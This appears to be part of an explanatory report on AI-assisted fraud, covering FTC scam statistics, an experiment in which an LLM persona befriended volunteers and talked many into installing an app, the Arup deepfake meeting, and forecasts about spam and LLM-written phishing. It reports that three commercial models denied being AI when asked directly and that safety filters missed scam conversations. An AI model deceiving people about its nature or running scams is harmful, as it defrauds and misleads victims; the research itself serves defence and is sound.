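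### Are criminals moving away from email?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, publishes unusually detailed figures on how fraudsters first contact people. The table compares its figures for 2024, from the *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* (2025), with those for 2025, republished in Experian's *U.S. Fraud and Identity Theft Losses Topped $15.8 Billion In 2025*.

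| First contact | Reports, 2024 | Reports, 2025 | Losses, 2024 | Losses, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 371,651 | 361,081 | $502 million | $569 million |
| Text | 246,784 | 411,424 | $470 million | $639 million |
| Phone call | 284,659 | 290,427 | $948 million | $1,108 million |
| Website or app | 186,663 | 221,923 | $976 million | $1,116 million |
| Social media | 186,826 | 197,776 | $1,858 million | $2,053 million |

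Text messages overtook email as the most reported contact method, with a 67% increase in one year. This increase probably overstates the move away from email, because the FTC also changed where it gets its reports. According to its *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2025), the FTC had by that summer added about 40 new sources of reports on toll scams, in which a text demands payment for a road toll that the recipient doesn't owe. Some of the extra reports therefore probably came from people who had also received such texts in earlier years, but whose complaints had never reached the FTC.

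Among losses with a known contact method, email's share changed much less, from 8.1% in 2024 to 7.9% in 2025. Among reports from people who lost money, email's share was about 10% in both years and text's was about 7%, according to the 2024 data book and a 2025 breakdown from the FTC (2026).

Some of the growth in text scams is probably real. ASIS International reports a US survey of victims, which new toll-scam sources could not have affected. In that survey, the share of attacks that began with a text or messaging app rose from 20% to 30% between 2024 and 2025, while email's share fell only from 30% to 27%. Social media's share fell by more than email's.

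Over a longer period, the biggest change in the FTC's figures is the growth in losses from scams that begin on social media. These reported losses rose eightfold, from $261 million in 2020 to $2.1 billion in 2025. All reported fraud losses grew by nearly 430%, or more than fivefold, over the same years, according to the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). So social media's share grew, but much of the eightfold increase reflects the growth in reported fraud generally.

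These figures have large gaps. Reports with a known contact method account for only about $7.2 billion of the $15.9 billion that people said they lost in 2025. The FTC also collected no reports during that year's government shutdown. It hears mostly from consumers, so it misses much of the fraud against companies.

The FBI classifies complaints by crime rather than contact method, so its report doesn't show how many scams began by email. But its total for business email compromise is more than five times the FTC's total for email. Criminals who want a company's money still have good reason to use email, because companies discuss their invoices there.

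Email was already a minor channel for scams in Singapore by mid-2025. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* (2025) did not list it among the five most common contact methods. Between the first halves of 2024 and 2025, cases that began on messaging platforms fell from 8,358 to 4,670, while those that began with a phone call rose from 2,763 to 3,204. A year later, 89% of cases began on an online platform, according to Marketing-Interactive's *eCommerce scams surge in SG* (2026).

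Singapore also shows that fraud can fall as AI improves. Scam cases fell by 14.4% in the first half of 2026, and losses fell by 17.9%, to S$410.6 million (Bernama's *Singapore Scam, Cybercrime Cases Fall 17.9 Pct In H1* (2026)). The fall in losses may be overstated. The police first put losses for the same months of 2025 at S$456.4 million, but the new comparison uses S$500.2 million. Against the original figure, the fall is only 10%, and the 2026 total may also rise as late reports come in.

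Most consumer losses with a known origin already began outside email, where the defences built for spam don't directly apply. The figures don't show that criminals are abandoning email.

### A week of chatting with a language model

In a romance-baiting scam, a fraudster befriends a stranger online, builds trust over weeks or months, and persuades the victim to put money into a fake investment platform. The FBI put 2025 losses from cryptocurrency investment fraud, which often works this way, at $7.2 billion. iTnews reported that investment scams made up $632 million of the $893 million in losses the bureau linked to AI.

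Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, most of them low-level scammers whom traffickers had forced to take part. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% had the job of finding victims and winning their trust. They followed scripts and communicated mostly by text, so a language model could plausibly do their work.

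All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT daily. Workers pasted in a victim's messages to get a draft reply, or had the model translate and polish replies they had written themselves. The operations routinely used face-swapping software for short video calls meant to prove the person in the photographs was real. But people still ran the conversations, and senior staff took over when it was time to ask for money. Insiders said cost was the main obstacle to full automation, because forced labour was still cheaper than paying for a model. Herley's argument about the cost of answering replies assumes the scammer has to pay for labour, but these syndicates paid very little.

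Gressel and colleagues ran an experiment on WhatsApp to find out whether a model could win someone's trust by itself. Thirty-two volunteers enrolled and 22 completed it. Each chatted with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day for seven days, believing both were human. One was a person with six hours of training in the scammers' methods. The other was a program built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. It added typing delays and small spelling mistakes, remembered earlier conversations and sometimes messaged first.

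On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The model persuaded 46% of volunteers (about ten people), and the human persuaded 18% (about four). Volunteers also trusted the model more on the average of three questionnaires (p = 0.007, so a gap this large would be very unlikely if volunteers trusted both partners equally). The model scored clearly higher on emotional trust and feeling connected, but its lead on reliability could have been chance.

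The result for trust is more convincing than the result for compliance. The human partners recommended a puzzle app and the model recommended a productivity app, under different pretexts, so some volunteers may have preferred one app. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending someone your savings. The human partners were university staff doing this as part of their job, and Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have more practice and far stronger motives.

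Still, the experiment shows that a 2025 model could keep up a friendship for a week without most people becoming seriously suspicious. One volunteer asked the partner whether he was using AI, accepted his denial, and later said, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." The researchers also told three commercial models to maintain a human persona, and the models denied being AI every time they were asked directly.

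Content filters did no better. Gressel and colleagues had a model write 250 week-long conversations covering the friendly stages of the scam, before anyone asks for money. They tested three filters that AI companies offer to developers, and none identified any of the conversations as a scam. One flagged 18.8% of them, but for the wrong reasons, such as classifying an affectionate joke as harassment.

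Two of the filters were designed to detect abusive language, so their failure is unsurprising. The third, Meta's Llama Guard 3, flagged 97.6% of fake tax demands but only 2% of the romance conversations. A phishing email has to include its request, but a romance scammer can send weeks of messages identical to those of an honest friend, which gives a text filter nothing to detect. Gressel and colleagues suggest that a filter might do better by following the whole conversation and looking for a sudden turn from affection to investments, but they did not test this.

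### The fake meeting at Arup

The fraud against Arup, a British engineering company, is one of the best-documented cases of video cloning. In early 2024, an employee in its Hong Kong office received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer (CFO) in Britain, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video meeting with what looked and sounded like the CFO and several colleagues. After the meeting, the employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million (about US$25 million).

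According to Hong Kong police, everyone in the video meeting except the employee was fake. The police believed the criminals had prepared the video in advance from public recordings. The figures on the screen gave instructions and hardly interacted with the employee, and the meeting ended abruptly. The criminals then continued by chat, email and further calls. They used AI to produce the faces and voices, but as far as anyone knows, people chose the victim, planned the story and collected the money.

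The first message had failed to convince the employee, but the video overcame that doubt. Short face-swapped calls serve the same purpose in romance scams. Seeing someone on a video call they arranged is therefore no longer good evidence of who they are. Calling the finance chief back on a known number would have been a much better check.

### Checking the caller, and listening on the phone

Caller authentication resembles DKIM signatures for email. Under the US system, STIR/SHAKEN, the caller's phone company attaches a signed statement to the call. In the strongest version, the company confirms that it knows the customer and that the customer has the right to use the number displayed. The receiving company checks the signature and can use the result to label or block the call. Large American phone companies had to adopt the system by mid-2021.

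Call signing has the same weakness as email authentication. A criminal who rents a number legitimately can get a valid signature, just as a phisher can for a lookalike domain. Signatures can also get lost when a call passes through older equipment.

Complaints about unwanted calls were about 48% lower in the 2025 fiscal year than in 2021, when the FTC received around five million (FTC, *Consumer Sentinel Network News*, 2026). Authentication may have helped, but the FTC and its partners were also tracing illegal calls back to the internet phone companies that let them into the country. They sent warning letters to more than 30 of these companies, and the FTC says this significantly disrupted the scams. This pressure on phone companies is more like the McColo shutdown than like filtering.

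Although there were fewer nuisance calls, losses from scams that began with a phone call rose by 17% in 2025. The median loss was $1,835, the highest of any contact method in the FTC's table. A criminal who makes fewer but more convincing calls can steal more money while drawing fewer complaints.

Some countries authenticate text senders too. Since 2023, organisations in Singapore that want their texts to show a name instead of a number have had to register the name, and texts from unregistered names are labelled "Likely-SCAM". The requirement doesn't cover messages sent through other services. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* attributes the recent fall in scams partly to orders requiring Apple, Google and Meta to combat impersonation. The police introduced other measures at the same time, so the fall doesn't show how well the orders worked.

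Scam detection on the phone itself avoids the problem of who can see the content. Google's version for calls uses a small language model that runs on the device and warns the user if the conversation resembles a scam, so the audio doesn't have to leave the phone. In principle, the same approach works for encrypted chat, because the phone has to decrypt a message to display it.

The evidence that it works is weak. In October 2025 Google publicised a survey it had commissioned, in which Android users were 58% more likely than iPhone users to say they had received no scam texts in the previous week. That comparison relies on people's memories and covers all of Android's protections, including ordinary spam filtering. It doesn't show how often a warning during a call stops someone from paying.

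A phone also has access only to its owner's conversations. Gmail can detect that 10,000 people have received similar messages, but a phone can't unless it shares some information about what it finds. The model on the phone therefore has to recognise the scam from one conversation, while the victim is still in it.

### Keeping the scammer talking

Defenders can also use language models to pose as victims. *Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) evaluated a system that wrote to 2,638 email addresses collected from spamtraps and similar sources. ChatGPT drafted the replies, and a person reviewed each one before it went out. The replies were meant to get the scammer to name a bank account or cryptocurrency wallet for the payment, so that banks could act against it.

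About half the scammers (1,285) answered, and 466 disclosed an account, or 17.7% of everyone the system wrote to. The study's headline figure of 32% counts only scammers who replied, though its totals would put that rate at 36%. The system sent about 20 messages for each disclosure. Half of the disclosures came within 3.3 days.

For most of the trial, staff could approve messages but did not edit them. In the last phase they could also rewrite the drafts, and the disclosure rate hardly changed (17.3% compared with 17.8%). Scammers disclosed their accounts faster in that phase, in 3.8 days on average instead of 8.9, but it lasted only 34 days, which left less time for slow disclosures to be recorded.

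Siadati and colleagues shared the accounts with financial institutions but did not measure how many the banks closed or how much money this saved. They also did not report how many of the 466 disclosures were for the same account. A criminal who loses one account can open or buy another.

The method combines two ideas from the fight against spam. It used spamtraps to find the senders, as blocklists do, and then a fake customer to uncover the payment account, as in the test purchases by Levchenko and colleagues. The trial used only email, so the results may not carry over to phone calls, where the system would have to sound like a person and answer without a pause. Chat should be easier, because Gressel's program kept 22 volunteers talking for a week and a defender could use much the same software on a scammer.

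Scambaiters have traditionally also tried to waste scammers' time, which will work less well if a model answers cheaply on the scammer's behalf. But the model still has to give willing victims instructions for sending the money, and it can't reliably distinguish real victims from scambaiters.

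## How good were earlier forecasts about spam and phishing?

Since 2002, people have predicted both the end of spam and the end of spam filters. Enough time has passed to check most of these forecasts, and the results help us decide how much to trust new forecasts about phishing.

### Would spammers give up?

Graham's *Will Filters Kill Spam?* (2002) contains the best-argued optimistic forecast. He hoped filters would make spam so unprofitable that spammers would stop sending it. If they kept sending it, people would at least see less of it.

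A filter that blocks 95% of spam cuts spammers' responses, and so their income, to a twentieth. Graham cited a spammer who charged $22,000 to reach 250 million addresses. If filters cut responses by a factor of 100, that mailing would be worth $220, which he doubted would cover the spammer's costs.

Spammers' income apparently did fall. Graham's spammer charged $88 per million messages, whereas the Storm botnet's pharmacy advertisements brought in about $8 in sales per million in 2008. But Storm's operators used other people's computers, so $8 was evidently enough to keep them sending, and a few months later spam made up 94% of all email. Graham's bolder hope failed, but his more modest one came true for users of the large mail providers, which block most spam before anyone sees it.

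Graham did better at predicting what spam would look like. He expected a few bland words followed by a link to an unfamiliar domain, and thought filters would depend on the link and the headers. By August 2003, he was regularly seeing such messages, and they made up most of the 0.3% of spam that his filter missed. Blocklists and sender reputation later used this kind of evidence.

### Can software now find your innocent words?

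Graham thought spammers couldn't outweigh their suspicious words with innocent ones because the best innocent words differed for each recipient. They were the names of friends and family and the terms people used at work, and spammers had "no way of figuring out what they are".

Software can now find some of the words that are typical of a recipient's legitimate mail. In the Braunschweig experiment, an automated search found public information about roughly half of the employees, so Graham's premise no longer holds for them, at least for work vocabulary. The names of friends and relatives are probably harder to find, unless the attacker has already broken into the mailbox. The researchers didn't test their emails against filters trained on each recipient's own mail, so nobody knows how much the public information would have helped.

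The premise also mattered less than Graham expected, partly because of his own advice. He urged AOL and Microsoft to start people off with a filter based on everybody's mail, since many users would never train their own. With a shared filter, an attacker only needs words that are innocent for the average user. A phisher who writes a plausible invoice also has few suspicious words to outweigh.

### Two years to a world without spam

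In January 2004, Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, told the World Economic Forum, "Two years from now, spam will be solved," according to CBS News' *Gates*. He described three methods: requiring the sender to solve a puzzle that only a person could solve, requiring the sender's computer to do a calculation that would take too much computing power to repeat millions of times, and letting people charge strangers for unwanted email. Gates expected payment to dominate in the long run. Contractor Calculator reported that he thought filters would "not be the magic solution".

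A Microsoft spokesman made a weaker promise in Datamation's *Gates predicts death of spam*, saying that spam would fall to "a very manageable level".

When the two years in Gates's prediction were up, CRN's *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target* (2006) reported that the payment idea was still as dead as it had been in 2004. The security company MX Logic found that spam had fallen from 77% of email in 2004 to 68% in 2005, but its chief technology officer said that users would hardly notice the difference. According to Cluley's *Microsoft admits Bill Gates was wrong*, Microsoft later reported that spam had reached 97% of email.

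One analyst interviewed by CRN, Maurene Caplan Grey, thought Gates had been right because filters had made spam manageable. If that counts as solving the problem, the solution came mainly from filtering, which Gates had played down. Grey worried less about advertising than about messages that carried malicious code or tried to steal people's identities, and her concern has proved more accurate than Gates's promise.

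Gates was right that senders would have to prove who they were. In 2006, however, neither Microsoft's Sender ID nor Yahoo's DomainKeys, a forerunner of DKIM, had broad support. Google's stricter rules for bulk senders took effect in 2024, twenty years after his 2004 speech.

### Predictions that filters would fail

In November 2002, a blogger predicted in *Spam Filtering's Last Stand* that Bayesian filters would stop working less than a year after they became widely used. Spammers would build their own filters and send only messages that passed. The recipient's filter could then catch the spam only by also blocking ordinary mail that resembled it.

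Readers objected that everyone's filter would be different. In *Spam Filtering's Last Stand, Part Two*, the blogger replied that a message that got past a good general filter would also get past a personal one at least 80% to 90% of the time. The blogger also proposed software that would guide a spammer, phrase by phrase, towards the most innocent wording, and estimated that writing it would take three weeks.

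The one-year deadline was badly wrong. AOL had released Bayesian filters by August 2003, and statistical filters remained useful long after 2004. The 80% estimate also looks too high, at least for padded spam. In Meyer's test, the same padding got most messages past a filter trained on public mail but none past a filter trained on his own mail. However, the test used crude padding rather than the careful wording the blogger had in mind.

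The reasoning held up much better than the predicted deadline. If spam and legitimate mail contain the same text equally often, no text filter can separate them. Tim Peters, the SpamBayes developer, conceded this in January 2003, in a discussion quoted by Wright (2003), in *OT*. But he pointed out that spammers used capital letters and bright colours because these brought in more responses, so bland spam might not sell. That probably helps explain why the filters lasted. This constraint does little to limit phishing, because a fake invoice is supposed to look dull.

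Some companies that sold competing products made similar predictions, which Graham-Cumming collected in 2006. Postini argued that innocent-looking words could get spam past a filter and that, once users corrected the mistake, the filter would start blocking real mail. Cloudmark's chief scientist described software that would keep picking random words until a Bayesian filter accepted the message. Neither company sold Bayesian filters. Process Software did, and it said the tricks had little or no success. Graham-Cumming observed that people's opinions seemed to depend on what they were selling.

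Each side was partly right. Adding random dictionary words to spam usually failed to get it past filters and could make it easier to catch, but adding carefully chosen words worked well. Postini's warning about blocked mail agreed with the experiment by Stern and colleagues, although spammers rarely seem to have tried that attack on purpose. You could often guess a company's opinion from what it sold, but not whether the opinion was correct.

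### Eighteen years from a remark to a one-cent email

In 2005, Lowd and Meek considered whether a filter could detect good-word attacks by looking for lists of unrelated words. They thought an attacker could easily hide such a list by searching the internet for paragraphs that contained the words. They added that a more sophisticated attacker could use a language model to turn the words into sentences.

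They didn't say when this might happen. Language models at the time mostly chose each word using statistics about the few words before it, so they could produce plausible phrases but not a coherent message. Graham's 2003 remark about AI had been just as vague.

Programs that wrote phishing messages were still limited in the late 2010s. *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (Hazell, 2023) describes one for Twitter, called SNAP_R. In a small experiment, it worked six times faster than a person and got a similar click rate, but it took considerable expertise to build and could write only basic tweets.

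By 2023, Hazell could generate a personalised email with GPT-3.5 for less than a cent. Lowd and Meek's idea had therefore taken about eighteen years to become cheap. Attackers also no longer needed the list of good words, because a model could rewrite the whole message.

### Early forecasts about language models

Hazell, who had no formal background in cybersecurity, used GPT-4 to write a program to download the Wikipedia page of every British member of parliament elected in 2019. GPT-3.5 turned the pages into short biographies, and the models then wrote phishing emails aimed at more than 600 members. Generating 1,000 emails with Anthropic's Claude would have cost $10 and taken under two hours.

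From this, Hazell predicted that each email would keep getting cheaper and that criminals would be able to personalise attacks on many more people, not just the most valuable targets. Hazell also predicted that criminals would automate whole campaigns, including conversations to win a victim's trust, with little or no human involvement.

The prediction about who could be targeted was right. EvilTokens personalised its emails and still broke into thousands of mailboxes. The prediction about cost is harder to judge. The Braunschweig researchers spent about 3 cents per email in 2026, more than Hazell had spent with GPT-3.5, because they paid for web searches and used several models. Cheaper models don't necessarily make each email cheaper, since an attacker can spend the savings on better research.

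Automation had advanced, but less than Hazell expected. In an experiment, a model could keep a friendship going for a week, but people still ran the conversations in the scam compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied.

*Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* couldn't show how many people would fall for spear-phishing emails written by language models. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) points out that low costs don't answer this question, and cites a later experiment in which GPT-4 did about as well as a communications professional.

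Hazell also cited the security company Darktrace as evidence that the attacks had begun. Darktrace had reported a 135% increase in "novel social engineering attacks" between January and February 2023 and attributed it to chatbots. If chatbots had caused the whole increase, they would have been used in 57% of the February attacks (1.35 / 2.35). Two years later, Hao and colleagues estimated that language models wrote at least about 14% of business email compromise (BEC) attacks. The two figures cover different categories of attack, but the gap is large enough to make Darktrace's explanation doubtful.

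The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) attaches probabilities to its forecasts. On the scale British government analysts use, "almost certainly" means at least a 95% chance, and "unlikely" means a 25% to 35% chance.

In January 2024, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* predicted that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks within two years. The NCSC expected less-skilled criminals to gain the most in phishing, and thought it almost certain that capable groups would sell AI tools to anyone willing to pay. That December, the NCSC (2024) reported in its annual review that criminals were already using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks, but this evidence comes from the same agency that made the forecast.

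The prediction about selling tools clearly came true, since by 2025 criminals could buy phishing kits with AI features. The prediction about volume is less impressive, even if it was correct. One common way to grade a forecast is the Brier score:

score = (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. Someone who gives a 95% probability to an increase that does happen scores 0.0025. If attacks had risen in nine of the previous ten years, someone who knew nothing about AI could have said 90% and scored 0.01, which is almost as good. The forecast also didn't specify how much of the increase AI would cause, which would have been the difficult part to predict.

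The next assessment, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, came out in May 2025. The NCSC expected attackers to improve existing methods instead of inventing new ones. Device-code phishing fits that forecast, since Microsoft had described it before EvilTokens made it widely available. The NCSC also thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027. It's too early to judge that forecast, and a single such attack wouldn't prove it wrong, because events with a 30% chance happen fairly often.

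The newest forecast is more specific about infrastructure than about phishing. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reported in November that AI malware was likely to hit British infrastructure by 2028. That forecast includes an event and a date, although investigators would still have to establish that the attackers had used AI. Telecompaper's *NCSC highlights growing threat of AI-enabled cyber attacks* reported only that AI was highly likely to increase the efficiency and scale of social engineering, which includes phishing. Almost any increase would fit that forecast because it includes no figure.

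### Right about the method, wrong about the date

| Forecast | Method | Timing | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graham, 2002 | Right about bland text and links | No date | People saw less spam, but spammers kept sending it |
| *Spam Filtering's Last Stand*, 2002 | Right about innocent wording | Wrong: within a year | Filters remained useful |
| Gates, 2004 | Wrong about payment, right about checking senders | Wrong: two years | Spam became manageable, mainly because of filters |
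| Lowd and Meek, 2005 | Right about language models | No date | None predicted |
| Hazell, 2023 | Right about cheap personalisation | No date | No estimate of losses |
| NCSC, 2024 | Right about AI tools for sale | Within two years for volume and impact | Nobody has measured AI's share of the increase |

Forecasters were most accurate when they predicted methods of evading filters. They could work out what would defeat a filter by studying how it added up evidence, without knowing when anyone would build the necessary software. The two people who set short deadlines for a complete change were far too early. Both expected that the existing email system would not last long, but providers kept adding defences to it.

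Predictions of direction also did well, but it was easy to predict more attacks. None of the forecasts in the table estimated how much money victims would lose, and nobody can yet say how much of that loss AI caused.

Forecasts about methods look good partly because of hindsight. Anyone searching old papers for an early mention of language models will find Lowd and Meek's sentence. Other researchers probably suggested methods that no spammer ever used, and nobody has a reason to look those up.
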